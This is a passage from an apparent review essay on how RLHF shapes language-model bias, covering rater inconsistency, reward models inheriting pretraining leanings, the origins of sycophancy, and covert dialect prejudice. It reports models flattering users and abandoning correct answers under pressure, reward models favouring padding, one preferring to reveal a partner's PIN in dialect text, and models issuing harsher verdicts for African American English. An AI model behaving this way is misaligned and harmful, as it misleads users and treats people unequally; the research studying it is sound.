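A ratio well below 1 means the rater scored prompts on the same theme more similarly than chance would predict. The more consistent half of raters, those with below-median ratios, gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the rest. If inconsistency were only noise around a shared opinion, the two groups should have had about the same average. Leaving out the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half the gap, or 6.6 points.

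The researchers then simulated panels of five raters, with a majority deciding whether each prompt was harmful. They report that removing the less consistent raters flipped the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. However, their detailed results show 17 flips among 150 prompts (11%) when only the more consistent half judged, and 11 flips when only the less consistent half did. The published figure seems to add the two counts, since 28 of 150 is just under 19%. Even 11% would matter to a developer deciding which requests a model should refuse.

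The ratio itself is a bigger problem, because it doesn't compare repeated judgements of the same prompt. Suppose one rater scores three privacy prompts 20, 50 and 80 according to how serious they are, while another gives all three 80. If their other scores are equally spread out, the first rater gets the higher ratio and is counted as less consistent, despite perhaps having judged more carefully. The experiment shows that filtering raters by this ratio changes the verdicts, but it can't show that the new verdicts are better.

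Age, education, politics and the other traits that Ghafouri and colleagues checked explained almost none of the variation in the ratio, so employers could not easily avoid these raters when hiring.

### Three replies

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that averaging over many labels cannot remove an effect that raters share, such as the response to the reactor wording. This is their reply to a possible defense of current practice, that RLHF works well enough because errors average out. But they did not train any models, and they leave open whether filtering or reweighting labels would improve a reward model.

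*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) comes closer to testing this. Fifty people compared chatbot answers and then explained some of their choices. In 200 cases, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected and presented it as their choice. Participants failed to notice 91% of the time, and some praised details found only in the rejected answer. Their failure to notice may partly reflect poor memory for unfamiliar text, so it doesn't prove that the original choices were arbitrary.

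Wu also trained reward models on HH-RLHF after randomly reversing some of the labels. Reversing 10% of them lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, but reversing about 16% halved the average gap between its scores for chosen and rejected answers. For a larger model, halving the gap took reversing about 33%. A developer who checked only accuracy could easily miss the damage. The correlation between reward and length rose from 0.16 to 0.29 when 30% of labels were reversed. Empty labels may therefore increase the influence of any weak bias that raters share, much as length dominated when Singhal and colleagues' reward model had learned little else. However, the reversals were artificial, and nobody knows what proportion of real labels are empty.

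A more technical reply is that better statistics could handle the problem, for example by adding terms to the Bradley-Terry formula for each rater's reliability and each item's difficulty. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such tools exist but object that different failures need different remedies. They say developers should discard non-attitudes, rewrite questions whose wording sways people, and keep real disagreements. Either approach needs raters to judge some items more than once, because a random choice and a weak preference can produce the same single label. They suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items.

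Inattention is a simpler explanation, since a rater who wasn't reading could also give the same greeting 10 and then 100. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that contradictions persist among people who pass attention checks, and that they vary with the wording and the subject. This response is convincing for the reactor prompts, where the average moved, but weaker for the greetings, where carelessness seems at least as likely as the lack of an opinion. The cause matters because better pay and closer checks might reduce carelessness but can't give raters opinions they don't have.

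### A hypothesis about distressing work

If raters construct preferences on the spot, their state of mind could affect what they choose. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that prolonged distress shifts raters towards answers that comfort users immediately, echo their feelings and put off practical advice. The distress could come from prompts about abuse or self-harm, or carry over from other work such as content moderation. They have no direct evidence for this hypothesis. Most of what is known about psychological strain in this kind of work concerns content moderators and safety labellers, and few public reports cover people who compare answers.

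Their model is simple. Let p₀ be the chance that a rater who isn't distressed picks the comforting answer, f the share of labels that come from distressed raters, and δ the amount by which distress raises that chance. Then

share of labels favouring the comforting answer = p₀ + fδ

With p₀ at 50%, f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, the comforting answer wins 53% of the time and gets a reward lead of 0.12. At β = 5, a base model that wrote both kinds of answer equally often would then write the comforting one 65% of the time. These values of f and δ are illustrative.

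Averaging would not remove a lasting shift of this kind even if raters worked separately, and shared working conditions would make the shift harder to measure. If 1,000 raters worked in groups of 200 and their choices within each group had a correlation of 0.1, they would provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions:

- Raters' preference for comforting answers grows as they see more distressing material.
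- The resulting style is strongest when users write about trauma or loneliness, and weakest on neutral questions.
- Models whose raters worked under different conditions differ most on prompts about trauma.
- Affected models offer more validation, relative to advice, when a user is distressed.
- They also refuse less often and offer more support in ambiguous cases, such as when a user mentions suicidal thoughts.

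Only the first prediction concerns the raters themselves, and testing it requires companies' private records. The other four concern models' answers, which could have the predicted style for another reason, such as a company wanting a warm chatbot. A proposed pilot would compare three training stages of Tulu 3, an open model, to check whether the style can be measured reliably, but it could not identify what causes the style. Records showing that raters' choices stayed stable over long sessions, after accounting for changes in topics and instructions, would count against the hypothesis.

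## The case that the bias comes from the models rather than the raters

A rater's bias, whether it comes from taste, instructions or distress, normally affects a chatbot through a reward model. Developers usually make a reward model by training an existing language model further on preference labels, so it already has biases from the text it learned from. Some researchers think that these biases, and shortcuts that reward models pick up in training, explain much of the bias that people blame on raters.

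### Love and freedom

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), Christian, Thompson and colleagues compared ten leading public reward models, four built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3 family. Each reward model scored single-word answers to 54 versions of the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Half the versions were about the best thing and half about the worst. The words came from a dictionary psychologists use to measure two kinds of value: agency, which concerns a person's own goals ("success", "freedom"), and communion, which concerns relationships ("love", "friends").

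The Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based ones did. For questions about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences had a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, meaning that the averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart, which the researchers call a medium effect. In both groups, though, the ten highest-scoring words included more communion words than agency words on average, with five and none for Gemma, and 3.7 and 2.3 for Llama.

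Christian and colleagues found the same split in the probabilities that two small models gave to the words after pretraining alone. Reward models usually start from the chat versions of Gemma and Llama, which Google and Meta had already trained on feedback, so a split found only in reward models could have come from those companies' raters.

They also compared the chat versions by running the formula for the ideal trained model in reverse. If training had turned model 1 into model 2, the reward must have been

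r(x, y) = (1/β) × log(p₂(y | x) / p₁(y | x)) + a constant for each prompt

They treated Llama as if it were Gemma after such training, and asked which words the imaginary reward favoured. The plain formula gives extreme values to junk words that neither model would ever write, so they weighted the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

score = ½(p₁ + p₂) × (log p₂ − log p₁)

A word with a probability of 40% in Gemma and 10% in Llama scores −0.35. A word that is a thousand times more likely in Llama than in Gemma scores almost zero if its probability in Llama is still tiny. "Freedom" had the highest score, and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of different sizes of Llama and Gemma.

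### The same labels on different models

To test whether preference labels remove the difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using identical labels and settings. On Skywork, a collection of about 77,000 preference pairs, the difference was largest at the start, shrank until about a third of the way through training, and never disappeared.

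In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a second collection, it took roughly 100,000 pairs to close the gap between Llama and Gemma. But reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more than Gemma's did, and that gap remained after 100,000 pairs. A striking gap between Llama and Gemma also remained in two public reward models that another group had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. That group had used a method designed to preserve the original model's ability to write text, and the method may have preserved the model's leanings too.

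Raters can't have caused the difference between two reward models trained on the same labels, but they may have caused some of what the two have in common, such as the general preference for communion. Inherited leanings are also easier to find in one-word answers about the greatest thing in the world, because preference labels presumably cover few such questions, so training probably changes those scores little. Labels should have more influence on a question that raters judge thousands of times, such as whether a list is better than a paragraph. And nobody can say whether "love" or "freedom" is the right answer, so the experiment shows that values carry over, but not that either set of values is a fault.

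### Reward models that disagree with people

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five features for which human judgments provide a standard: length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They used 100 questions for each.

For every question, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add the feature, for instance by padding it, and then rewrote the padded version to remove the padding. Because any rewriting by GPT-4o might change an answer in other ways, the researchers compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original.

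Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers then tested four reward models, all trained on Skywork, and three LLM judges. The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons, averaged over the five features. The LLM judges also disagreed with people, most about length and vagueness. They chose the sycophantic answer roughly 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

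Part of the 39.4% reflects disagreement among the human judges. The researchers counted a 3–0 vote as full agreement and a 2–1 vote as two-thirds, so three people choosing at random between two answers would average 75%. The judges averaged 72% on length and 74% on sycophancy. They could also call a tie, which complicates the comparison. Still, a majority verdict on these pairs clearly means little, and no reward model could match it reliably.

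Comparing how often the reward models and people preferred the edited answer is more informative. The reward models chose the longer answer 60.1% of the time, while people chose it only 33.7% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The reward models chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. The reward models chose the sycophantic answer slightly less often than people did.

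The vagueness results need more caution because three of the researchers judged those answers themselves. They did so because the questions were about research on language models and required expertise.

### Were the labels to blame?

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of the bias in 2,500 of the Skywork pairs. An answer was chosen 65.5% of the time when it alone was structured as a list, and 54.4% of the time when it alone contained jargon. Across the edited pairs, the presence of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The researchers conclude that training magnifies small patterns in the labels.

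This explanation works better for some features than for others. The training labels slightly favoured jargon, and the reward models were close to neutral about it, so they hardly magnified any bias. The people who judged the edited pairs differed from both, perhaps because jargon stands out when it is the only change. For length, the correlation in the training labels was about the same as in the new human verdicts, which mostly went against the longer answer. The reward models' tendency to score longer answers higher must therefore have come from somewhere else, such as the underlying language models or some quality that usually goes with length.

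Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the Skywork labels as human preferences, but the collection pools several datasets with different kinds of labels. HelpSteer2 contains ratings by people, while OffsetBias contains deliberately flawed answers that language models wrote and that were labelled as rejected. We therefore can't read the collection's 65.5% preference for lists as a measure of raters' taste.

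Bharadwaj and colleagues propose a correction to the labels. They take pairs in which neither answer has a given feature, such as padding or jargon, and have GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They then train the reward model on these pairs, in which the answer with the feature is always the rejected one. With 500 to 1,000 examples per feature, the model's disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a standard test of reward models hardly changed.

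Most of that improvement came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by 22.7 percentage points, and jargon, where it fell by 17. Disagreement fell by only 3.4 points for length and rose by 4.7 for structure and 3.8 for sycophancy, and these three changes are small enough to be chance. The increases make sense because the reward models had not given structure or sycophancy more weight than people did, so the extra training pushed them too far the other way. A developer who uses this method has to know beforehand that the reward model gives a feature more weight than people do.

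### Were the base models already sycophantic?

A similar argument about sycophancy began in 2022 with *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, by Perez and colleagues at Anthropic. In their prompts, a user gives a short biography and an opinion, then asks the model whether it agrees with a claim. One user is a researcher called Alice who thinks her field is making good progress. Large models strongly preferred the answer that matched the user's view, even without RLHF, and the amount of RLHF made little difference. Perez and colleagues suggested that models learn this from the internet, where people often talk to others who share their views.

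In *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size* (2023), the blogger nostalgebraist ran one of the same tests on OpenAI's models. Two of the large base models agreed with the user about 54% of the time, where 50% would be neutral, and size made no clear difference. Some of OpenAI's later models, which had further training, were clearly sycophantic. An OpenAI employee replied that the base version of GPT-4 scored 56.7%.

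One of the original researchers wondered whether the two tests had measured agreement differently. Anthropic had counted how often the agreeing answer was the more likely one, while nostalgebraist had averaged its probability. Using Anthropic's method gave much the same result, as did restoring a few missing words at the end of the prompt. Another commenter suspected that Anthropic's "base" models had already had some training to act as assistants, but Perez said they had not. The remaining explanation is that the two companies' base models really do differ, most likely because they learned from different text.

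Later work suggests that "sycophancy" covers at least two behaviours with different histories. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions. They separated how firmly a model held its answer from how far a suggestion moved it:

lead = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

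push = lead before the suggestion − lead after it

A suggestion can change a model's answer only if its push toward the suggested answer is at least as large as the original answer's lead, measured here as the natural log of the ratio of the two probabilities. Suppose a base model gives its own answer 80% and the suggested one 10%, a lead of 2.1. A push of 2.5 changes the answer. If later training moves the probabilities to 98% and 0.5%, the lead is 5.3 and the same push no longer changes the answer. The trained model looks more independent, although the suggestion influences it just as much.

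Suggestions already swayed every base model, and a professor's had more effect than those of a stranger who is usually wrong. But mentioning an option without endorsing it had at least half the effect of a professor's recommendation, so much of this is closer to priming than to deference. However, when the user objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their answers, while all the trained versions changed their answers more often.

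Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, attribute even the first behaviour to later training. Llama's base model switched from a right answer to the one a misleading cue suggested on 11 questions, against about 5,950 for its chat version. Three other model families showed a similar contrast. These are counts, not rates, so a base model that seldom answered correctly in the test's format would have had few chances to switch. Qwen was the exception: its base model switched on 5,580 questions and its chat version on about 3,680. Qwen's developers had used earlier Qwen chat models to filter and write some of the pretraining text, and Gupta and colleagues think this may be why. If they are right, a base model can learn this behaviour from chatbots that raters helped to train.

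The largest study falls between these positions. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) followed 30 models through 741 saved stages of training. They inserted a moral verdict as the model's own earlier answer, had the user disagree, and compared how often the model changed its verdict with how often it did so after a neutral reply. Most of the models began yielding before any post-training. In one version of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the user's disagreement raised the chance of a changed verdict by 24 percentage points at the end of the first stage of pretraining, and by 59 points soon after the developers added instruction-style text.

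But later training mostly determined which questions a model yields on most. For one version of Tülu 3, using the checkpoint from just after preference training to predict the released model's pattern removed 85% of the remaining error, while using a sibling model trained differently from the same base removed only 19%.

### Preference training without raters

Yang and colleagues make the most direct case against blaming preference training for sycophancy. They tested three open models on three benchmarks after each stage of training. After instruction tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

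The results of Yang and colleagues give little evidence about what effect human labels would have had, so they don't clear raters of blame. Two of these models learned from preference labels that raters did not supply. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that Tülu 3's labels came from a GPT judge. For OLMo 3, GPT-4.1 judged about half the pairs. For nearly all the rest, the developers simply labelled the answer from a large Qwen model as chosen and the answer from a tiny one as rejected.

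Preference training did increase sycophancy in some tests. Blank and colleagues found that it raised how often OLMo 3 dropped a correct answer under pressure, from 12% to 32%. On the most similar benchmark, Yang and colleagues had found a much smaller rise, from 60.5% to 63.8%. The two groups used different questions and kinds of pressure, so how much sycophancy predates preference training depends heavily on the test.

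The increase that Blank and colleagues found is strange because, when only one of two answers endorsed a user's false premise, the labels favoured that answer just 10.6% of the time. But the large Qwen model was 22.5 times as likely as the tiny one to back down under pressure, and OLMo 3 apparently picked up this difference from thousands of innocent-looking answers. Training on only the Qwen pairs produced a rate of 35%. When the researchers swapped the labels so that the tiny model's answers were always chosen, the rate fell to 0.6%.

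So preference training can make a model sycophantic even when no rater has rewarded agreement. In other cases, human labels can favour agreement too. People may also have an indirect influence. Yang and colleagues note that chatbots wrote many of the example answers used for instruction tuning, and those chatbots had already been through preference training.

### Inherited, exaggerated or invented

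A reward model might inherit a bias from the language model it is trained from, amplify one in the labels, or develop one found in neither. For example, if raters prefer complete answers and complete answers tend to be long, the reward model could learn to favor padding. An experiment could distinguish these cases by training reward models from several language models on the same pairs, once with the original labels and once with labels rebalanced so that answers with the suspected feature win half the time. Researchers could then edit answers to add or remove that feature and measure how much the reward changes.

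| Source of the bias | Original labels, different language models | Rebalanced labels |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited | The lead differs from one language model to another | The lead remains and matches the language model's own leaning |
| Exaggerated | The lead is larger than the labels imply | The lead disappears |
| Invented | The lead appears even if the labels don't favour the feature | The lead remains, but the language model has no such leaning |

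If raters chose the feature 60% of the time, the labels would imply a lead of 0.41, so a lead of 0.8 that vanished after rebalancing would be exaggeration. Each study has carried out part of this design. Christian and colleagues kept the labels fixed and changed the language model, so their evidence for inheritance is strong. Blank and colleagues kept the language model fixed and reversed the labels, but they trained chatbots directly, without a separate reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues edited the answers, but the public reward models they tested had all been trained on the same collection, so their results don't show whether the preference for length was inherited or invented.

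The effects of the explanations multiply, so a larger effect from one doesn't imply a smaller effect from another. Suppose a base model writes the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, odds of 1.5. A reward model built from it inherits a tendency to score the longer answer 0.1 higher, and the raters' labels add another 0.41. At β = 5, the inherited difference multiplies the odds by about 1.6 and the raters' difference by 7.6, so the trained model writes the longer answer 95% of the time. With neutral raters the figure would be 71%, and with a neutral base model and no inherited difference it would be 88%.

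## Whether human feedback removes prejudice or only its open expression

Language models can pick up prejudices from the text they learn from. Several researchers argue that training on human feedback removes the open prejudice and leaves the rest, which would make models look fairer than they are. Raters usually prefer the alternative to an openly racist answer, so training makes such answers rare. But a model can also treat people unequally, for instance in the jobs it suggests to them, without any single answer looking offensive.

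### The same message in two dialects

The best-known evidence comes from Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They adapted the matched-guise test, in which linguists play people the same message in two dialects and ask what the speakers are like. Any difference in the answers should come from the dialect.

Hofmann and colleagues gave language models tweets in African American English, a dialect with its own grammar, along with translations into standard American English. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation began "I am so happy". The prompts never mentioned race. After each tweet, the model had to complete a sentence about the kind of person who would say it, and the researchers recorded how probable it found adjectives such as "lazy" and "intelligent". Across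 2,019 pairs of tweets, an adjective's association with the dialect is

q = average of log(P(adjective after the African American English version) / P(adjective after the standard version))

A score of 0 means the dialect makes no difference. If "lazy" has a probability of 2% after one version and 1% after the other, that pair contributes log 2, or 0.69. The researchers also used unpaired tweets, because people who speak different dialects often write about different things.

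They tested 12 models, including versions of GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and compared the results with a series of studies, begun in 1933, in which Americans chose adjectives to describe ethnic groups. The models' associations with the dialect matched the 1933 answers most closely and were more negative than those in any of the human studies. But when the prompts explicitly mentioned Black people, the adjectives that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 associated most strongly with them were all positive.

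The dialect also affected decisions. The models linked African American English with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and standard English with psychologist, professor and economist. In imaginary trials, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When defendants had already been found guilty of murder, the models sentenced 27.7% of those who used African American English to death, compared with 22.8% of those who used standard English.

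The only evidence in these trials was a tweet that had nothing to do with any crime. Hofmann and colleagues designed them this way to isolate the effect of dialect, so the percentages don't measure how much dialect would matter alongside a real case file. They also tested other dialects and text with errors, and found that a general dislike of non-standard English could not adequately explain the results.

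### Before and after feedback training

Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had no training on human feedback, with GPT-3.5 to see what that training had changed. In the table, favourability is the average rating of the five most strongly associated adjectives, from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). Strength is how much more the model associates Black people, or the dialect, with the 1933 stereotypes than with other adjectives.

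| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Race named: favourability | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Race named: strength | 0.14 | −0.12 |
| Dialect only: favourability | −1.15 | −1.03 |
| Dialect only: strength | 0.15 | 0.19 |

Both changes for named race are statistically significant, but neither change for dialect is. The gap between open and hidden prejudice therefore grew because open prejudice shrank. Hofmann and colleagues say in their discussion that models trained with human feedback show stronger hidden prejudice, but this comparison doesn't establish that hidden prejudice grew or that it stayed the same. The averages come from nine prompts, and their spread is consistent with anything from a 16% fall in the strength of the dialect stereotypes to a 60% rise.

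This comparison also covered only one pair of models, and both are now old. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, ran a better-controlled test by doing the training themselves. They took small base models from Meta and Mistral, trained them on the human preference labels in HH-RLHF, and repeated the matched-guise test. With Meta's Llama 3, they tried three training methods, two other preference datasets and a longer run. The associations with dialect kept the same overall pattern each time, while those with named races changed more easily.

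Llama 3's pattern differed from the one Hofmann and colleagues had found. It linked African American English with both very favourable and very unfavourable adjectives, and standard English with neutral ones. Barnhart and colleagues also adjusted only a small set of added weights, so fuller training might have had a larger effect. Meta's own chat version of Llama 3, which had much more training, had a flatter pattern, but it associated nearly all the adjectives more with standard English.

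*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) also found dialect bias in models from 2024. Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4-series model rated tweets for 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The tweets in African American English got worse ratings, and the gap widened when the models saw both versions together, as they might when ranking job applicants.

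Telling the models which dialect they were reading increased the bias. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues, who had found that models judged people more favorably when race was explicit. But Hofmann and colleagues named a race and showed no tweet, while Kondapally and colleagues named a dialect and kept the tweet. Models may have learned to avoid expressing prejudice in response to the word "Black" but not in response to the name of a dialect.

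*Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) gives another example of prejudice expressed politely. When models imitated African American speakers, they relied on stereotypes about the speakers' upbringing, but wrote in a more positive tone than real people had.

### Why raters could miss it

Human feedback could remove open prejudice and leave subtler prejudice in place even if the raters were not prejudiced themselves. A rater can recognize an insult from a single answer. But suppose a model suggests that one user become a cook and another become a professor, and the users differ only in dialect. The unfairness is visible only when the two conversations are compared, and a rater normally compares answers within one conversation, where "cook" is a respectable suggestion.

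The formula for the ideal trained model leads to the same conclusion. Suppose "lazy" has a probability of 2% after the African American English tweet and 1% after the standard one, and raters dislike the word equally in both cases. Training that makes it a hundred times less likely leaves probabilities of about 0.02% and 0.01%. The model hardly ever calls anyone lazy, but the ratio between the two dialects is still about 2, so the matched-guise score barely changes. The score would fall only if raters penalised "lazy" more heavily after the African American English tweet. They may well penalise it more heavily when a prompt names Black people, because the stereotype is then obvious.

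This is an inference from the formula, but it fits the explanation given by Hofmann and colleagues, who point out that common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. Kondapally and colleagues tried such training by teaching a model to give both versions of a tweet the same score. This reduced the bias for some traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but the improvement was inconsistent when the model compared them side by side.

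### How reward models score the dialect

Raters could also add to the problem by giving text a lower score because it is in African American English. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this in 17 public reward models. They took 1,843 prompts from a standard test, each with a chosen and a rejected answer, and used software to translate the prompts and answers into African American English (which they call African American Language).

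On text translated into African American English, the reward models were on average 4 percentage points less likely to give the chosen answer the higher score. All 17 did worse, 12 of them significantly. In one case, a user asked for their partner's iPhone PIN. One reward model preferred a refusal when the exchange was in standard English, but an answer revealing the PIN when it was in African American English.

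All 17 reward models gave higher scores to the standard English version of an answer than to its translation into African American English, by between 0.44 and 1.03 standard deviations. They did so even when the user had written in African American English, so training on these scores would push a chatbot to reply in standard English.

The penalty may partly reflect the translation software. Speakers of the dialect had approved the software's grammar rules, but student reviewers gave the respelled text only 3 out of 5 for naturalness, and one translated answer has "uploat" for "upload". A reward model that penalizes misspellings would give such text a lower score in any dialect. When Mire and colleagues used human-written text, nine reward models scored African American English higher, six scored standard English higher and two showed no significant difference. This test is also imperfect,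 because most of the text was tweets without a prompt, which reward models don't normally score.

Three of the 17 models could help to locate the cause, because their names indicate that they were trained with direct preference optimisation. Mire and colleagues score such a model by how much more likely an answer became during preference training, which cancels out any leaning the model had beforehand. All three favoured standard English on the translated text, which would point to the preference labels as the cause, but they favoured African American English on the human-written text. Because these results conflict, it is hard to attribute any specific bias to the labels.

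It is also unclear whether a fair reward model would favour replies in standard English. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. Rewarding replies in standard English may therefore match what many of these users want. That preference does not justify the lower accuracy, which gives them worse service for the same request.

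### Association tests in people

Another line of research borrows the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists introduced in 1998. In the race version, a person sorts faces and words as quickly as possible using two keys. In one round, white faces share a key with pleasant words, and Black faces share the other with unpleasant words. Another round reverses the pairings. Most people are faster in the first round, and the difference in reaction time is their score. It measures how strongly a person associates the categories, even if that person sincerely claims to have no prejudice.

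Researchers disagree about whether the score predicts a person's behaviour. *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025) cites research linking implicit bias to outcomes in hiring, healthcare and criminal justice. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls the findings mixed. It quotes a 2019 meta-analysis by Kurdi and colleagues, whose results varied so much between studies that they suggest asking under what conditions the test predicts behaviour, rather than whether it does.

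Psychologists also disagree about what causes the score. Apsel and Jones (2026) describe two views in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*. The traditional view is that the score reveals a personal attitude that someone can't or won't express, while a newer one is that it reflects patterns in what the person has seen and heard. *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep* supports the newer view with evidence from ordinary writing, where African American names appear near negative words more often than European American names do. On this view, people can have a high score without believing the stereotype. The explanation fits language models even better, since they learn from these patterns.

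### Association tests in models

Bai and colleagues, whose study appeared in *PNAS* in 2025, turned the test into a written task. The prompt lists words such as "wedding" and "office" and tells the model to write one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, after each. The score is

bias = share of Julia's words that are about home + share of Ben's words that are about work − 1

A balanced list scores 0 and a completely stereotyped one scores 1. If Julia gets five of the seven home words and Ben gets five of the seven work words, the score is 0.43.

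GPT-4 did very well on existing tests of open bias. When a question invited a stereotype but didn't give enough information to answer, it correctly said that it couldn't tell 98% of the time. On the word-association task, however, GPT-4 and seven other models trained to avoid bias showed stereotyped associations on average for 19 of 21 stereotypes. In one run, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black".

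The researchers then asked for decisions, such as whether Julia or Ben should lead a workshop on weddings and which of them should lead one on management. These were biased too, though less strongly. GPT-4's odds of making a biased decision were 2.68 times as high after a fully stereotyped list as after a balanced one, enough to raise a 50% chance to 73%. But GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so it may simply have stayed consistent with the list it had just written.

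A model's score on an indirect test of bias is only analogous to a person's. The model is not under time pressure, and researchers record its choices instead of its speed. Bai and colleagues warn against comparing the two kinds of score, and add that an indirect test doesn't show whether a bias is conscious or unconscious. The definition of implicit bias used for raters requires someone to be unaware of a cue's effect, and nobody has established what that would mean for a language model.

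*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the base version of Llama 3 70B with the version Meta had trained further. Agreement with openly racist statements fell from 49.6% to 8.1%. But in a word-association task, where 50% would be neutral, the model linked "black" with negative words, guilt or weapons more often after the further training, in 91.4% of answers compared with 64.1% before. The word-association result is harder to interpret because "black" is also a colour.

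When Sun and colleagues replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the trained model's figure dropped from 91.4% to 38.5%, below neutral. When they made clear that the words meant colours, it was 93.6%. They conclude that training had made the model less likely to think of race when a prompt was ambiguous, so its safeguards did not activate. In a smaller model, making the internal representation of "black" more about race reduced the bias from 97.3% to 71.2%, which supports this explanation. But if the trained model took "black" to mean a colour, part of the 91.4% reflects an association between darkness and bad things, and it seems wrong to call all of it racial prejudice.

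Scores also depend on whether the model reasons before answering. Apsel and Jones gave Bai and colleagues' word task to newer models. With reasoning turned on, Claude Opus 4.1's average score fell from 0.59 to 0.18. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.13, compared with 0.41 for GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason by default. Scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 hardly changed. Reasoning had no comparable effect on associations unrelated to social groups, so the improvement probably came from models recognising a sensitive topic. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found no significant benefit from reasoning in ten models tested on medical topics.

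### Extra effort on unfamiliar pairings

Lee and Lai wanted a measure closer to reaction time. In a study since published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, they counted the tokens a reasoning model writes before it answers. The prompt states a rule, such as "always categorize men as related to career and women as related to family", and asks the model to classify a name. In the other condition, the rule is reversed. Both rules are easy to follow, so any difference in token count should come from how well the rule fits familiar associations.

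OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more tokens on average when the rule went against the stereotype, and the difference was significant in nine of ten tests. DeepSeek-R1 showed a smaller effect in eight of them. On race and gender, Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead used more tokens when the rule matched the stereotype. Its responses often included a remark that the task looked like an Implicit Association Test.

The models' refusals differed in the same way. About 85% of o3-mini's refusals came when the rule contradicted a stereotype, while 84% of Claude's came when the rule matched one. Lee and Lai attribute this to differences in safety training. That is plausible, but they had no versions of the models from before that training to compare.

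All five models also used more tokens when the rule paired insects with pleasant words and flowers with unpleasant ones. This isn't prejudice, and raters have presumably given little feedback on it. Models seem to use more tokens for any unusual pairing, so the results for race and gender could come entirely from patterns in the training text.

### Can raters be blamed?

Pretraining is enough to produce hidden prejudice. GPT-2 and several of the other models that Hofmann and colleagues tested had no human feedback, yet they associated African American English with negative traits. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) tested 77 models and found that nearly all the base models among them favoured their own group and disparaged others when completing sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". African American English makes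 up only 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major training datasets, according to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), and Hofmann and colleagues note that some of what appears online is parody by outsiders. Reward models can inherit such biases from the language models they are built on.

Sun and colleagues provide the best evidence that later training can strengthen a hidden association, because their two models shared the same pretraining. But Meta's later training combined several steps, and the association apparently grew stronger because the model no longer detected race. That could be a side effect of raters penalising any mention of race, or of examples Meta wrote to avoid the subject.

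Raters may be directly biased against African American English. Mire and colleagues cite research in which tweets in the dialect were more likely to be labelled offensive. If raters show the same bias when comparing chatbot answers, their labels would teach a reward model to penalise the dialect. But none of these studies had raters compare the same answer in both dialects, so nobody knows whether raters show this bias, or whether it depends on their background.

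That comparison would be the first half of a proper test. The second half would adapt the rebalanced-label experiment proposed for reward models, using three copies of one base model. One copy would learn from the raters' actual choices, another from labels corrected so that dialect made no difference, and a third would skip preference training. If the first copy scored worse than the second on a matched-guise test, the raters' labels would have caused the difference. If all three scored about the same, the prejudice would have come from earlier training, and the raters would only have failed to remove it. Barnhart and colleagues compared models with and without preference training and mostly found that they scored about the same, but they did not have the corrected labels.

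## Whether human votes can tell a better answer from a more pleasing one

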